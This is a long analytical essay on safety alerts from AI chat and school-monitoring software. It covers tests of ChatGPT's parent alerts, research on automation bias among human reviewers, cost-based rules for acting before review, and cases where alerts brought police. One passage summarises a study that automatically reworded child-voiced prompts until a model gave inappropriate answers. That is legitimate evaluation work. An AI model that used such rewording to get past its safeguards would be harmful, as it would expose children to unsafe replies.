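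OpenAI's first report on teen use, in October 2026, was an obvious place to publish the number of alerts. Reuters' account of the report, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), includes the average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT and how they respond to reminders to take a break, but no count of alerts.

### Which topics produced alerts

Independent testers have posed as teenagers to try to find out how the alerts work. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin studied which topics trigger an alert across seven risk areas: physical harm, pornography, privacy violence (such as finding out where someone lives), health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware.

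The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write opening prompts in a child's voice for each area and age group. A program sent these prompts to OpenAI's model and reworded each one until the model gave an inappropriate answer or 15 rewordings had failed. People then typed a selection of the prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website, using a child's account with parental controls on, and watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts. ChatGPT 5 graded the replies, and human raters checked every reply it marked as harmful and a tenth of the rest.

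Physical harm triggered alerts most often. Pornography and some health questions triggered them occasionally, while privacy violence, fraud, hate speech and malware never did. In two examples the researchers describe, an alert about physical harm came after four minutes and one about health came after 12. A person could read a short exchange in that time, so the speed does not show whether anyone did.

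OpenAI's current list of reasons for an alert includes none of the four areas that produced no alerts, so the lack of alerts there is not evidence of a malfunction. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because it is not on the list either. OpenAI may have changed its rules since the test, or those conversations may have also touched on a listed topic. Ersoz and colleagues recommend that OpenAI cover more topics or let parents choose them. Each added topic would send more flags to the reviewers.

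A language model wrote the prompts, and no specialist in child development checked whether children write that way. The test is therefore better evidence of which subjects can trigger an alert than of how often a real child's messages would.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media first tested the alerts in November 2025. Some never arrived, and the others took from 24 to more than 48 hours. Its larger test, published in October 2026 in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, had two parts.

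In one part, testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. They played four characters aged 13 to 17: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed, one who restricted her eating and one who purged. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

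The other part ran for weeks on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts on 13 clinical conditions. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. They again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Neither alert included the time of the conversation that triggered it, and no more arrived as the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

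A prompt can call for a hotline number but not a message to a parent, and a parent who has just been told that their child is suicidal does not need another alert after every sentence. These numbers therefore do not mean that ChatGPT missed 249 out of 251 alerts. A better measure is how soon the first alert comes after a clear disclosure. By that measure, after the launch ChatGPT met OpenAI's target on the long-running account but missed it on all the new ones.

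The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user. But the account that received the later alerts was also paid, while the new ones were free, and it had probably been linked for longer. One of those alerts dates from August 28, three days after testing resumed, which is hard to reconcile with a need for weeks of history unless the account had been in use earlier.

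The eating-disorder results need further caution because, according to the institute, alerts on that subject did not go live until September 10, more than two weeks into this round of testing. Conversations about disordered eating before that date could not have produced an alert. The long-running account received its alert on the subject on September 11.

The tests also revealed little about other countries, since all the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. They did show that faster alerts are possible. When the institute tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The institute acknowledges that those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT.

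### The dispute over linking

OpenAI replied that many of the new accounts may not have been ready. When the institute sent it a draft to check, the company said a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It then updated its help page to mention a delay. A spokesperson told Reuters that most of the testing might have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active.

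The wait applies only once, when a family links its accounts. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said the company uses the time to confirm the parent's identity, because connecting a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. The representative said linking is often much faster and repeated the commitment to send alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked.

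Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and that none had produced a timely alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, wrote on the institute's behalf that it had seen failures well beyond the linking period and that OpenAI's explanation did not change its conclusion.

OpenAI's reply is a good explanation for the accounts linked for less than three hours, but not for the others. The institute does not say how many accounts were in each group. Even a small number of the others would matter, because if alerts worked half the time, six failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 64 attempts. Outside the test, a parent who links the accounts at 10 p.m. because of something their child said at dinner may have no alerts until 1 a.m., and at the time of the test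 OpenAI had not told parents to expect this delay.

### Why outsiders can't locate the failure

For an alert to arrive, the link must be active, the classifier must flag the conversation, a reviewer must reach the flag and approve it, and the message must be delivered. A tester sees only the first message and the parent's inbox, so they can't tell which step stopped a missing alert. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, where a missing alert could be due to OpenAI's policy, the classifier's threshold or a problem with email.

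Suppose testers make 100 clear disclosures on properly linked accounts and receive 45 alerts. The classifier may have flagged 50 of the conversations and the reviewers approved 90% of those, or it may have flagged 90 and the reviewers approved half. The testers can't tell which happened from the alerts alone. A lower classifier threshold would help in the first case, but in the second it would give more work to reviewers who are already rejecting half of the true flags.

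A late alert is just as ambiguous. The alert that came three days after the first disclosure may have sat in a queue for most of that time, or the classifier may have flagged nothing until the third day, after which a reviewer approved the alert in ten minutes. OpenAI counts its hour from "the prompt". If that means the prompt the software flagged, the company could meet its target even when the parent is told three days after the first disclosure.

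Testing can also change how a reviewer behaves. An account that goes through 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks does not look much like a real child's, and a reviewer who noticed this might reasonably dismiss the flag. That would count as a missed alert in the test, even though the same reviewer might have recognized a real teenager in danger.

OpenAI could resolve much of this from its own records. For each test account, it could look up when the link became active, whether the software flagged the conversation, when a reviewer opened the flag and what the reviewer decided. Sharing those records with the testers would not expose any child's conversation, because adults wrote all the test messages.

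## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The base-rate example assumed that reviewers discard 95% of the false flags. Most of the evidence on how well real people catch a machine's mistakes comes from people in other jobs, such as judges, doctors and call screeners at child-protection hotlines.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

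An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. A reviewer with discretion has real power, but often uses it badly. Police in London who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to jail defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. Under policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, the reviewer is usually supposed to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But in experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

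Green also sees a contradiction in human review. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm. The public may accept a bad algorithm because a person is supposedly checking it, and when something goes wrong, the people who chose the algorithm can blame its operators. After Detroit police arrested a Black man over a false facial recognition match, the software's makers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company that sends a parent a wrong alert could likewise blame a reviewer who had five minutes to decide and no say over the classifier's threshold.

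The contradiction is weaker for children's messages. Companies use classifiers because nobody could read every message, and a person may well be better than the software at recognizing a joke in a single message. Green's worries about false security and blame still apply. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

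### Accepting a wrong flag and missing what has no flag

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as when a reviewer sends an alert about the 14-year-old's chemistry homework because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a danger because the machine gave no warning.

Reviewers who see only flagged conversations cannot catch what the software missed in the others, and they may also miss things in the conversations they do see. Ziadeh and Knoche note in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) that mentally tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. If the software highlights "i can't go on like this", a tired reviewer could miss an earlier line about being hit at home.

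Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller gap among clinicians who used an AI tool to help diagnose autism in children.

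| Who judged | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

These gaps overstate the damage from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also raise accuracy above what people achieve alone. An older meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. The radiologists were also rating mammograms for an experiment, so carelessness would not have harmed any patients.

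### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare call screeners a tool that used government records to score each family from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported to the hotline again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

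The county later discovered that some families' scores were too high or too low because database queries had returned zeros where the family did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

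The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labeled mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They overrode the other 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the families investigated under a wrong label may have needed an investigation for reasons the score did not reflect.

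Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners judged well, since in the same 11-to-15 range the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

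The screeners were better at catching missed cases than at stopping false alarms. They could catch missed cases because they handled every call, including those with low scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the screeners' access to the original records, time to look at them, and experience of doing the job without a score.

This early study examined an accident rather than a planned experiment. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, which were themselves only predictions. The study also excluded calls about bodily injury and sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate, so it gives no evidence about the most acute reports.

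Later work on the same tool broadly supports the screeners' judgment. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which summarizes two such studies, reports that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. It also reports that screeners received little information about the tool, thought it unreliable, and made a game of working out how it behaved. The size of the racial effect is uncertain. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) describes a rerun of the original study, done after the county's analysts advised the researchers to identify children and exclude active cases differently.

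### A randomized trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether children were better off. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this with a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone first reported a household, the researchers randomly assigned it to a group whose scores staff could see or to a control group whose scores stayed hidden. Each household kept its assignment for any later reports.

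Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They read the hotline report aloud. If the family was in the score group, they could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal. The algorithm calculated the score mainly from the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote one down in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

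Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so the result did not depend on the agency's own opinion of its decisions. Their index combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. Harm on this index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (*p* = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, though this was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).

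The evidence is promising but not conclusive. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and with a different method the main result might not have been statistically significant at the 5% level. They found no clear change in how often children were removed from home or reported again.

The teams made better choices about which families to investigate but, surprisingly, did not investigate more families in total or more of those with high scores. Children whose families they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group, and investigators were more likely to find injuries when they visited. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score needed less effort to piece together a family's history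 and could give more attention to the new report.

The effects on disparities are less certain. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in using their statistical software. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. That gap almost disappeared when teams could see the scores, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

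The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They assumed in the algorithm's favor that dropping the staff's investigations of other children would do no harm. Even so, staff using the algorithm did at least as well as the simulated rule under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rule would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did.

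There is experimental evidence that people with the algorithm did better than people without it, but only a simulation suggests that they did better than the algorithm alone. The trial also did not plant any wrong scores. It shows that advice can improve people's decisions, but not whether people catch bad advice.

### Why the reviews disagree

Recent reviews differ on how serious automation bias is among professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche list nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to care about the answer, and two others gave experts tasks unlike their usual work. When experts did the kind of task they normally do, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the effect could occur because participants had little incentive to check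 the advice.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, which they often override. But frequent overrides do not show that judges correct the scores well. In the first randomized field trial, judges with the tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time but mispredicted reoffending at least as often as judges without it. In a separate study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out relevant facts it lacked. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

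Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, are more worried, and conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Studies in medicine have found both too much and too little reliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of 57 studies, but also clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an error. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

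Much of the disagreement makes sense if people's reliance on a machine depends on the task, the effort of checking and the machine's record. A reviewer of children's messages may have a strong incentive to be careful but also a long queue. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people start to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In the base-rate example, 22 of every 23 flags are wrong. A reviewer who has dismissed 22 homework assignments in a row may also dismiss the girl's message too quickly when it comes.

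### Judging before seeing the score

A simple remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's output. Green calls this promising, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that it can lead to more accurate decisions and more appropriate use of AI. The Colorado teams did something similar by reading the new report aloud before looking up the score.

People who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer can still be swayed by its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. By those figures, the feedback improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time,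 since 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26. Flags that are right 4.3% of the time fall far below that threshold, so seeing the software's verdict would make reviewers less accurate if they were as easily swayed as these participants.

Reviewers know that the software flagged a message because it is in their queue. A company can hide the score, the category and the highlighting until the reviewer has made a first judgment, but to hide the flag itself, it would have to add unflagged conversations to the queue.

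Another approach is to show the machine's advice only when its confidence is fairly high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed cases. For suicide alerts, the additional missed cases could outweigh the benefit.

A warning alone is even less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

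### Known test cases in the queue

A company can also test its reviewers by adding to their queue invented conversations, or old ones whose outcome it knows. The evidence that this improves review is indirect. The fault in Allegheny and the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment similarly exposed people to errors that researchers could identify. They show that the method can measure how often people catch mistakes, but not that regular testing makes people better at catching them.

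The measurement takes few cases. Suppose a good reviewer approves 95% of true flags and a poor one approves 80%. Of 20 test cases that deserve an alert, the good reviewer will wrongly dismiss one on average and the poor reviewer four. The poor reviewer has about a 7% chance of dismissing at most one. The company would also need harmless test cases, since a reviewer who approves everything would get a perfect score on the first 20.

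Test cases might also counter the habit of dismissing flags, because they make real danger seem less rare. But reviewers may learn to recognize the test cases, and a company must make sure that none of them ever produces a real alert. Bengio and colleagues note that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. It would therefore make sense to include some convincing but wrong flags in a new reviewer's first week. The mammogram experiment, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust.

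### Sampling what nobody acted on

Test cases measure how well reviewers perform, but finding the children the software missed requires reviewing a sample of unflagged conversations, like the 600 from Ash. The best argument for doing this comes from Allegheny, where screeners investigated about 30% of the cases shown to them with the lowest scores. Nobody would have looked at those families if the system had shown screeners only the high-scoring cases.

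Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold is more efficient than reading a random sample, but it would miss a disclosure of abuse that the software scored near zero. A company could do both, reading a large sample from just below the threshold and a small random sample of everything else.

A second reviewer can also check a sample of dismissed flags, which does not expose any new children to review. In the base-rate example, the first reviewers dismiss about 952 flags a week, about two of which concern a child in danger. Checking a random tenth of them would take about eight hours a week at five minutes each, and would find one such child every four or five weeks. That may be worthwhile for the child, but test cases are a better way to identify reviewers who need help, because the sample finds mistakes too slowly.

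### Time and authority to disagree

Reviewers who can't reject a flag, or have no time to think about it, offer little protection. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that its effect on automation bias may depend on the task. The evidence on effort is clearer. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to fix a mistake when doing so took extra work.

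If the reviewer's screen allows approval of an alert with one click but requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature to dismiss it, reviewers will probably approve too many. Allegheny had a similar rule for its highest scores, which carried a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval to override. The study cannot separate the effects of the label and the approval requirement, but with both in place, screeners followed 57% of the wrong labels.

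The Colorado trial gives some support for leaving the final decision to staff. In the control group, top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate went on to suffer much more harm than average. When teams could see the scores, the top-scoring children they passed over suffered only slightly more than average. Requiring teams that saw the scores to investigate every top-scoring child would therefore have added little.

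The example of the judges shows that authority alone is not enough. It also helps to know why a reviewer disagreed, and Green lists written reasons for overrides among the measures that need testing. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests recording what would have changed each decision. A reviewer might write, "Dismissed because the lines above are a chemistry problem. Without them, I would have sent an alert." A second person could check that reason against the conversation, which a click alone would not allow. Lumbroso developed the idea for supervising AI agents and supports it only with illustrations, so its value for reviewing alerts is unproven. A company would have to require the note for approvals as well as dismissals so that both take equal effort.

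Reviewers also need to stay able to judge without help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumors unaided after several months with AI support. The Allegheny screeners had learned their job before they had the tool, but a new reviewer at a chatbot company may never have assessed a conversation that software had not already flagged.

### From a family's records to a chat excerpt

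The hotline results probably make review of chat messages look more effective than it is. A call screener hears from someone worried about a child and can look up the family's history. In Colorado, the algorithm had the history but not the new allegation, so people and software each contributed something. A reviewer at a chatbot company reads much the same text that the classifier processed. The reviewer may understand it better, but usually can't ask a teacher or consult a record.

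Suppose in 300 of the 1,000 false flags in the base-rate example, nothing in the excerpt shows that the child is safe. The excerpt might be the last page of an untitled story, or a joke whose first half was spoken aloud. If reviewers forward half of those and 5% of the other 700, parents receive 185 false alarms instead of 50. Precision after review falls from 46% to 19%, although the reviewers are just as careful. More training would not help much, because the excerpt lacks the information reviewers need.

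Showing reviewers more of the conversation would help in some of these cases, but it would reduce the child's privacy and slow the review. Reviewers still would not know what happened at school that day.

Hotline staff have other advantages over chat reviewers. The Colorado teams discussed each family until they agreed, while a chat reviewer may work alone. A hotline team can learn from an investigator's visit whether it was right to worry, but a reviewer who alerts a parent may never learn what the parent found. This lack of feedback matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laypeople predicted reoffending considerably better in a study that told them immediately whether they were right than in studies that did not.

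One part of the reviewer's job may be easier than a screener's. The text of a message is sometimes enough to show whether it is a quotation from a novel. Predicting whether a family will lose custody of a child within two years, as a screener must, is much harder. Reviewers should therefore be fairly reliable at discarding obvious homework, but much less reliable at deciding whether an ambiguous sentence means that a girl is in immediate danger.

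School officials are more like the hotline staff. A counselor who receives an alert from Gaggle may know the student, and can talk to her or ask her teacher about the assignment. This may partly explain why officials in Lawrence dismissed so many of Gaggle's alerts, though nobody has shown that they were right each time. The person best placed to catch the mistake therefore learns of the student's message only because the alert has already gone out.

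## When a system may act before a person has looked

Human review can take two minutes or a whole night. For most flags the wait does no harm, because most flagged children are safe, but a child who has taken an overdose may die before anyone looks. A company or school therefore has to decide in advance what its software may do at once and what must wait for a reviewer.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

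The following rule is only an illustration of the trade-off. As before, *p* is the probability that a flagged child is in danger. *D* is the harm that waiting does to a child in danger, and *C* is the harm of acting on a false alarm. *r* is now the share of false alarms that review would stop.

If the system acts at once, every false alarm does its harm, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits, each child in danger loses *D*, and the false alarms that get past the reviewer still cost *C*. The average cost is then *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*. Acting at once is better when

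*pD* > (1 − *p*)*rC*.

The left side is the harm caused by the delay, and the right side is the harm that review prevents. In the base-rate example, *p* is 4.3%. If reviewers stop 95% of false alarms, the system should act first only when *D* is at least about 21 times *C*. If they stop only half, the threshold falls to about 11 times. If they approve every alert, waiting for them has no benefit because they stop no false alarms.

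The earlier cost rule gave a similar figure, 22, but it concerned whether to act at all, so it compared a false alarm with everything the action might prevent. *D* covers only what the child loses because help comes later, which is often much less. An alert that reaches the 14-year-old's mother at 12:40 will usually do most of the good it would have done at 11:40.

### Helplines, parents and police

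The table below uses the same invented costs as the earlier rule. It assumes that review takes an hour and that this delay reduces the good a parent or the police could do by a tenth. It also assumes that a helpline number shown an hour late is useless, because the child has probably closed the page.

| Action | *C* | *D* | Act before review when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
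| Alert a parent | 50 | 200 | 19% |
| Send the police | 500 | 300 | 61% |

On these numbers, a flag that is right 4.3% of the time justifies showing the girl a helpline immediately, but someone should read the conversation before anyone tells her mother or the police.

OpenAI divides the steps in a similar way for adults, who can name a "trusted contact" for ChatGPT to notify if they seem at risk of suicide. OpenAI says that when the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT immediately tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The contact gets a message only if reviewers agree that the concern may be serious.

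Restricting a conversation is a stronger step than offering a helpline but a milder one than sending an alert. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs of someone fixating on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending a chat by mistake does little harm, because a teenager who was only curious can open a new one. Pausing an account by mistake does more harm, but a pause follows a series of chats, so there is usually time for a person to read them first.

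Stronger evidence can justify faster action. If the girl writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, *p* is far above 4.3%, and *D* is also higher because she may die if help comes an hour later. If waiting an hour would lose the full 3,000 that a police visit could save, the threshold for sending officers falls from 61% to 14%. But if a reviewer can look within two minutes, *D* drops to about 100 and the threshold rises to 83%. A company that keeps a reviewer on duty for the few messages of this kind will therefore rarely need to send the police before a person has looked.

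The rule also does not account for children in danger whose flags a reviewer would wrongly reject. Those children lose the whole benefit of the action, not just the part lost to delay. If reviewers reject 5% of true flags, the average loss from review in the parent's row rises from 200 to 290, and the threshold for alerting the parent at once falls from 19% to 14%.

OpenAI has described a case of this kind, though it concerned violence against others. In June 2025 its software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who months later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The company's vice president of global policy wrote to a Canadian minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the same account (O'Leary, 2026).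 There were months in which to act, so speed was not the problem. With looser criteria, OpenAI should catch more such people, but police will also visit more people who would never have hurt anyone.

### When nobody answers

A system that waits for review needs a second rule for when no reviewer is available. Suppose the girl's flag would sit unread until 8 a.m., when an alert might be too late to help. *D* is then the full 2,000 that a parent could prevent, and the threshold for alerting her mother falls to 2.3%, so a flag that is right 4.3% of the time passes. If *D* rises by 200 for each hour of delay, the system should send the alert at once whenever the expected wait is longer than about five hours.

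That result depends heavily on how much harm a false alert to a parent does. If the harm were twice as great, the threshold would be 4.5% and the alert should not go out. An unreviewed alert should at least include a note that nobody has read the conversation, so that the mother knows how much weight to give it. The threshold for involving the police stays near 14% however long the wait, so this flag alone never justifies sending officers to the girl's home.

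A parent who does not respond after a reviewer has confirmed the concern presents a different problem. If a mother sleeps through a text message at midnight, her daughter is no more likely to be in danger than before, but there is one fewer way to help her. The sensible next step is to phone the mother, then to try another adult or a crisis counselor who can talk to the girl. ChatGPT cannot try a second parent, because a teenager can link to only one. The police should be involved when a person has read the conversation, judges the danger to be imminent and cannot find anyone closer.

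Schools have handled alerts at night in different ways. WHYY's *School districts across Pa. are monitoring students online* describes the around-the-clock version of GoGuardian Beacon, another product that monitors students. Its crisis team responds to signs of active suicide planning when school staff can't, which adds another judgment before anyone visits the child. A company manager told one school board that the team could head off false alarms. In Baltimore City, however, the police responded to Beacon alerts when staff were unavailable.

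### What happened when alerts reached the police

WHYY reported that 44% of teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the police had contacted at least one student at their school over behavior that monitoring software flagged. The survey does not show how many of those contacts were justified. In the cases reporters have described in detail, software started the process, but people or a law determined what the police would do.

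In Neosho, Missouri, officers woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the middle of the night because of a poem she had written years before. The girl was in no danger, but the visit shook her. Her father said, "It's not like they sent a social worker." Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* retells the case from an investigation by The New York Times.

The software mistakenly treated an old poem as a sign of present danger. A guidance counselor made the decision to call the police, and she told the girl's mother that she had felt she had no choice. The counselor said she could not have forgiven herself if she had done nothing and the girl had harmed herself. Her reason is understandable, but it concerns her own guilt over a missed case and leaves out the harm of a false alarm to the family. The parents were asleep in the same house, so a phone call that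 woke them would have brought an adult to the girl without bringing armed officers to the door.

The counselors also had little time for each alert. Talmage Clubbs, the district's director of counseling, told the Times that alerts took up about a quarter of Clubbs's working hours and a third of the other counselors'. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class.

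In the Tennessee case, Gaggle's software did not identify the 13-year-old's joke as a reply to her friends' teasing. Under Gaggle's published procedure, human reviewers should also have read the exchange before the school received it. The state's reporting law then gave little discretion to a principal who thought the girl was joking.

The law required a report, but the police and a court chose much of what followed. According to Lurye, the girl's mother said officers interrogated and strip-searched her daughter, who spent the night in a jail cell. Her parents said in a lawsuit that they could not talk to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of home confinement, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school. The judge did not have to decide within minutes on the basis of one flagged line, so the software's mistake cannot explain the sentence. Gaggle's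 chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

Polk County, Florida, had 72 involuntary examinations out of nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, or about one for every seven alerts. The published numbers do not show how often the software was wrong. The examinations took place under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The software cannot order an examination, because a person has to decide that the child meets the legal standard.

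Some of the other 430 or so alerts may have been accurate, since a parent or counselor may have helped many of those children without force, and some of the 72 examinations may have been unjustified. Polk has more than 100,000 students, and its safety program received about one alert a year for every 800 of them, far fewer than in Vancouver, Washington, where alerts concerned one student in ten. Polk's program probably received only the more serious cases. Outsiders could judge the alerts and the officers separately only if the district published what the examining clinicians concluded and whether anyone had first tried a less forceful response.

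Other cases moved even faster. Lurye describes a girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. A student journalist who interviewed the teacher said the students "were taken away like five minutes later". That speed could save lives if the students had a weapon, but it left almost no time to find out whether they were only venting.

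### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Staff can correct a false alert within minutes and still fail to stop the police. On October 20, 2025, officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of chips. The alert came from Omnilert, software that searches school camera images for guns. Like the systems that read students' messages, it sends its flags to human reviewers.

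The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) confirms that staff had cancelled the alert before the police came. The district says that Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. and that by 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the county police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

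The reviewers caught the machine's mistake in two minutes. Under the district's procedure, only its central safety office was supposed to call the police, and only after confirming an alert. But other staff received the same alert by text "for awareness purposes", without human review, and nothing prevented them from calling the police themselves.

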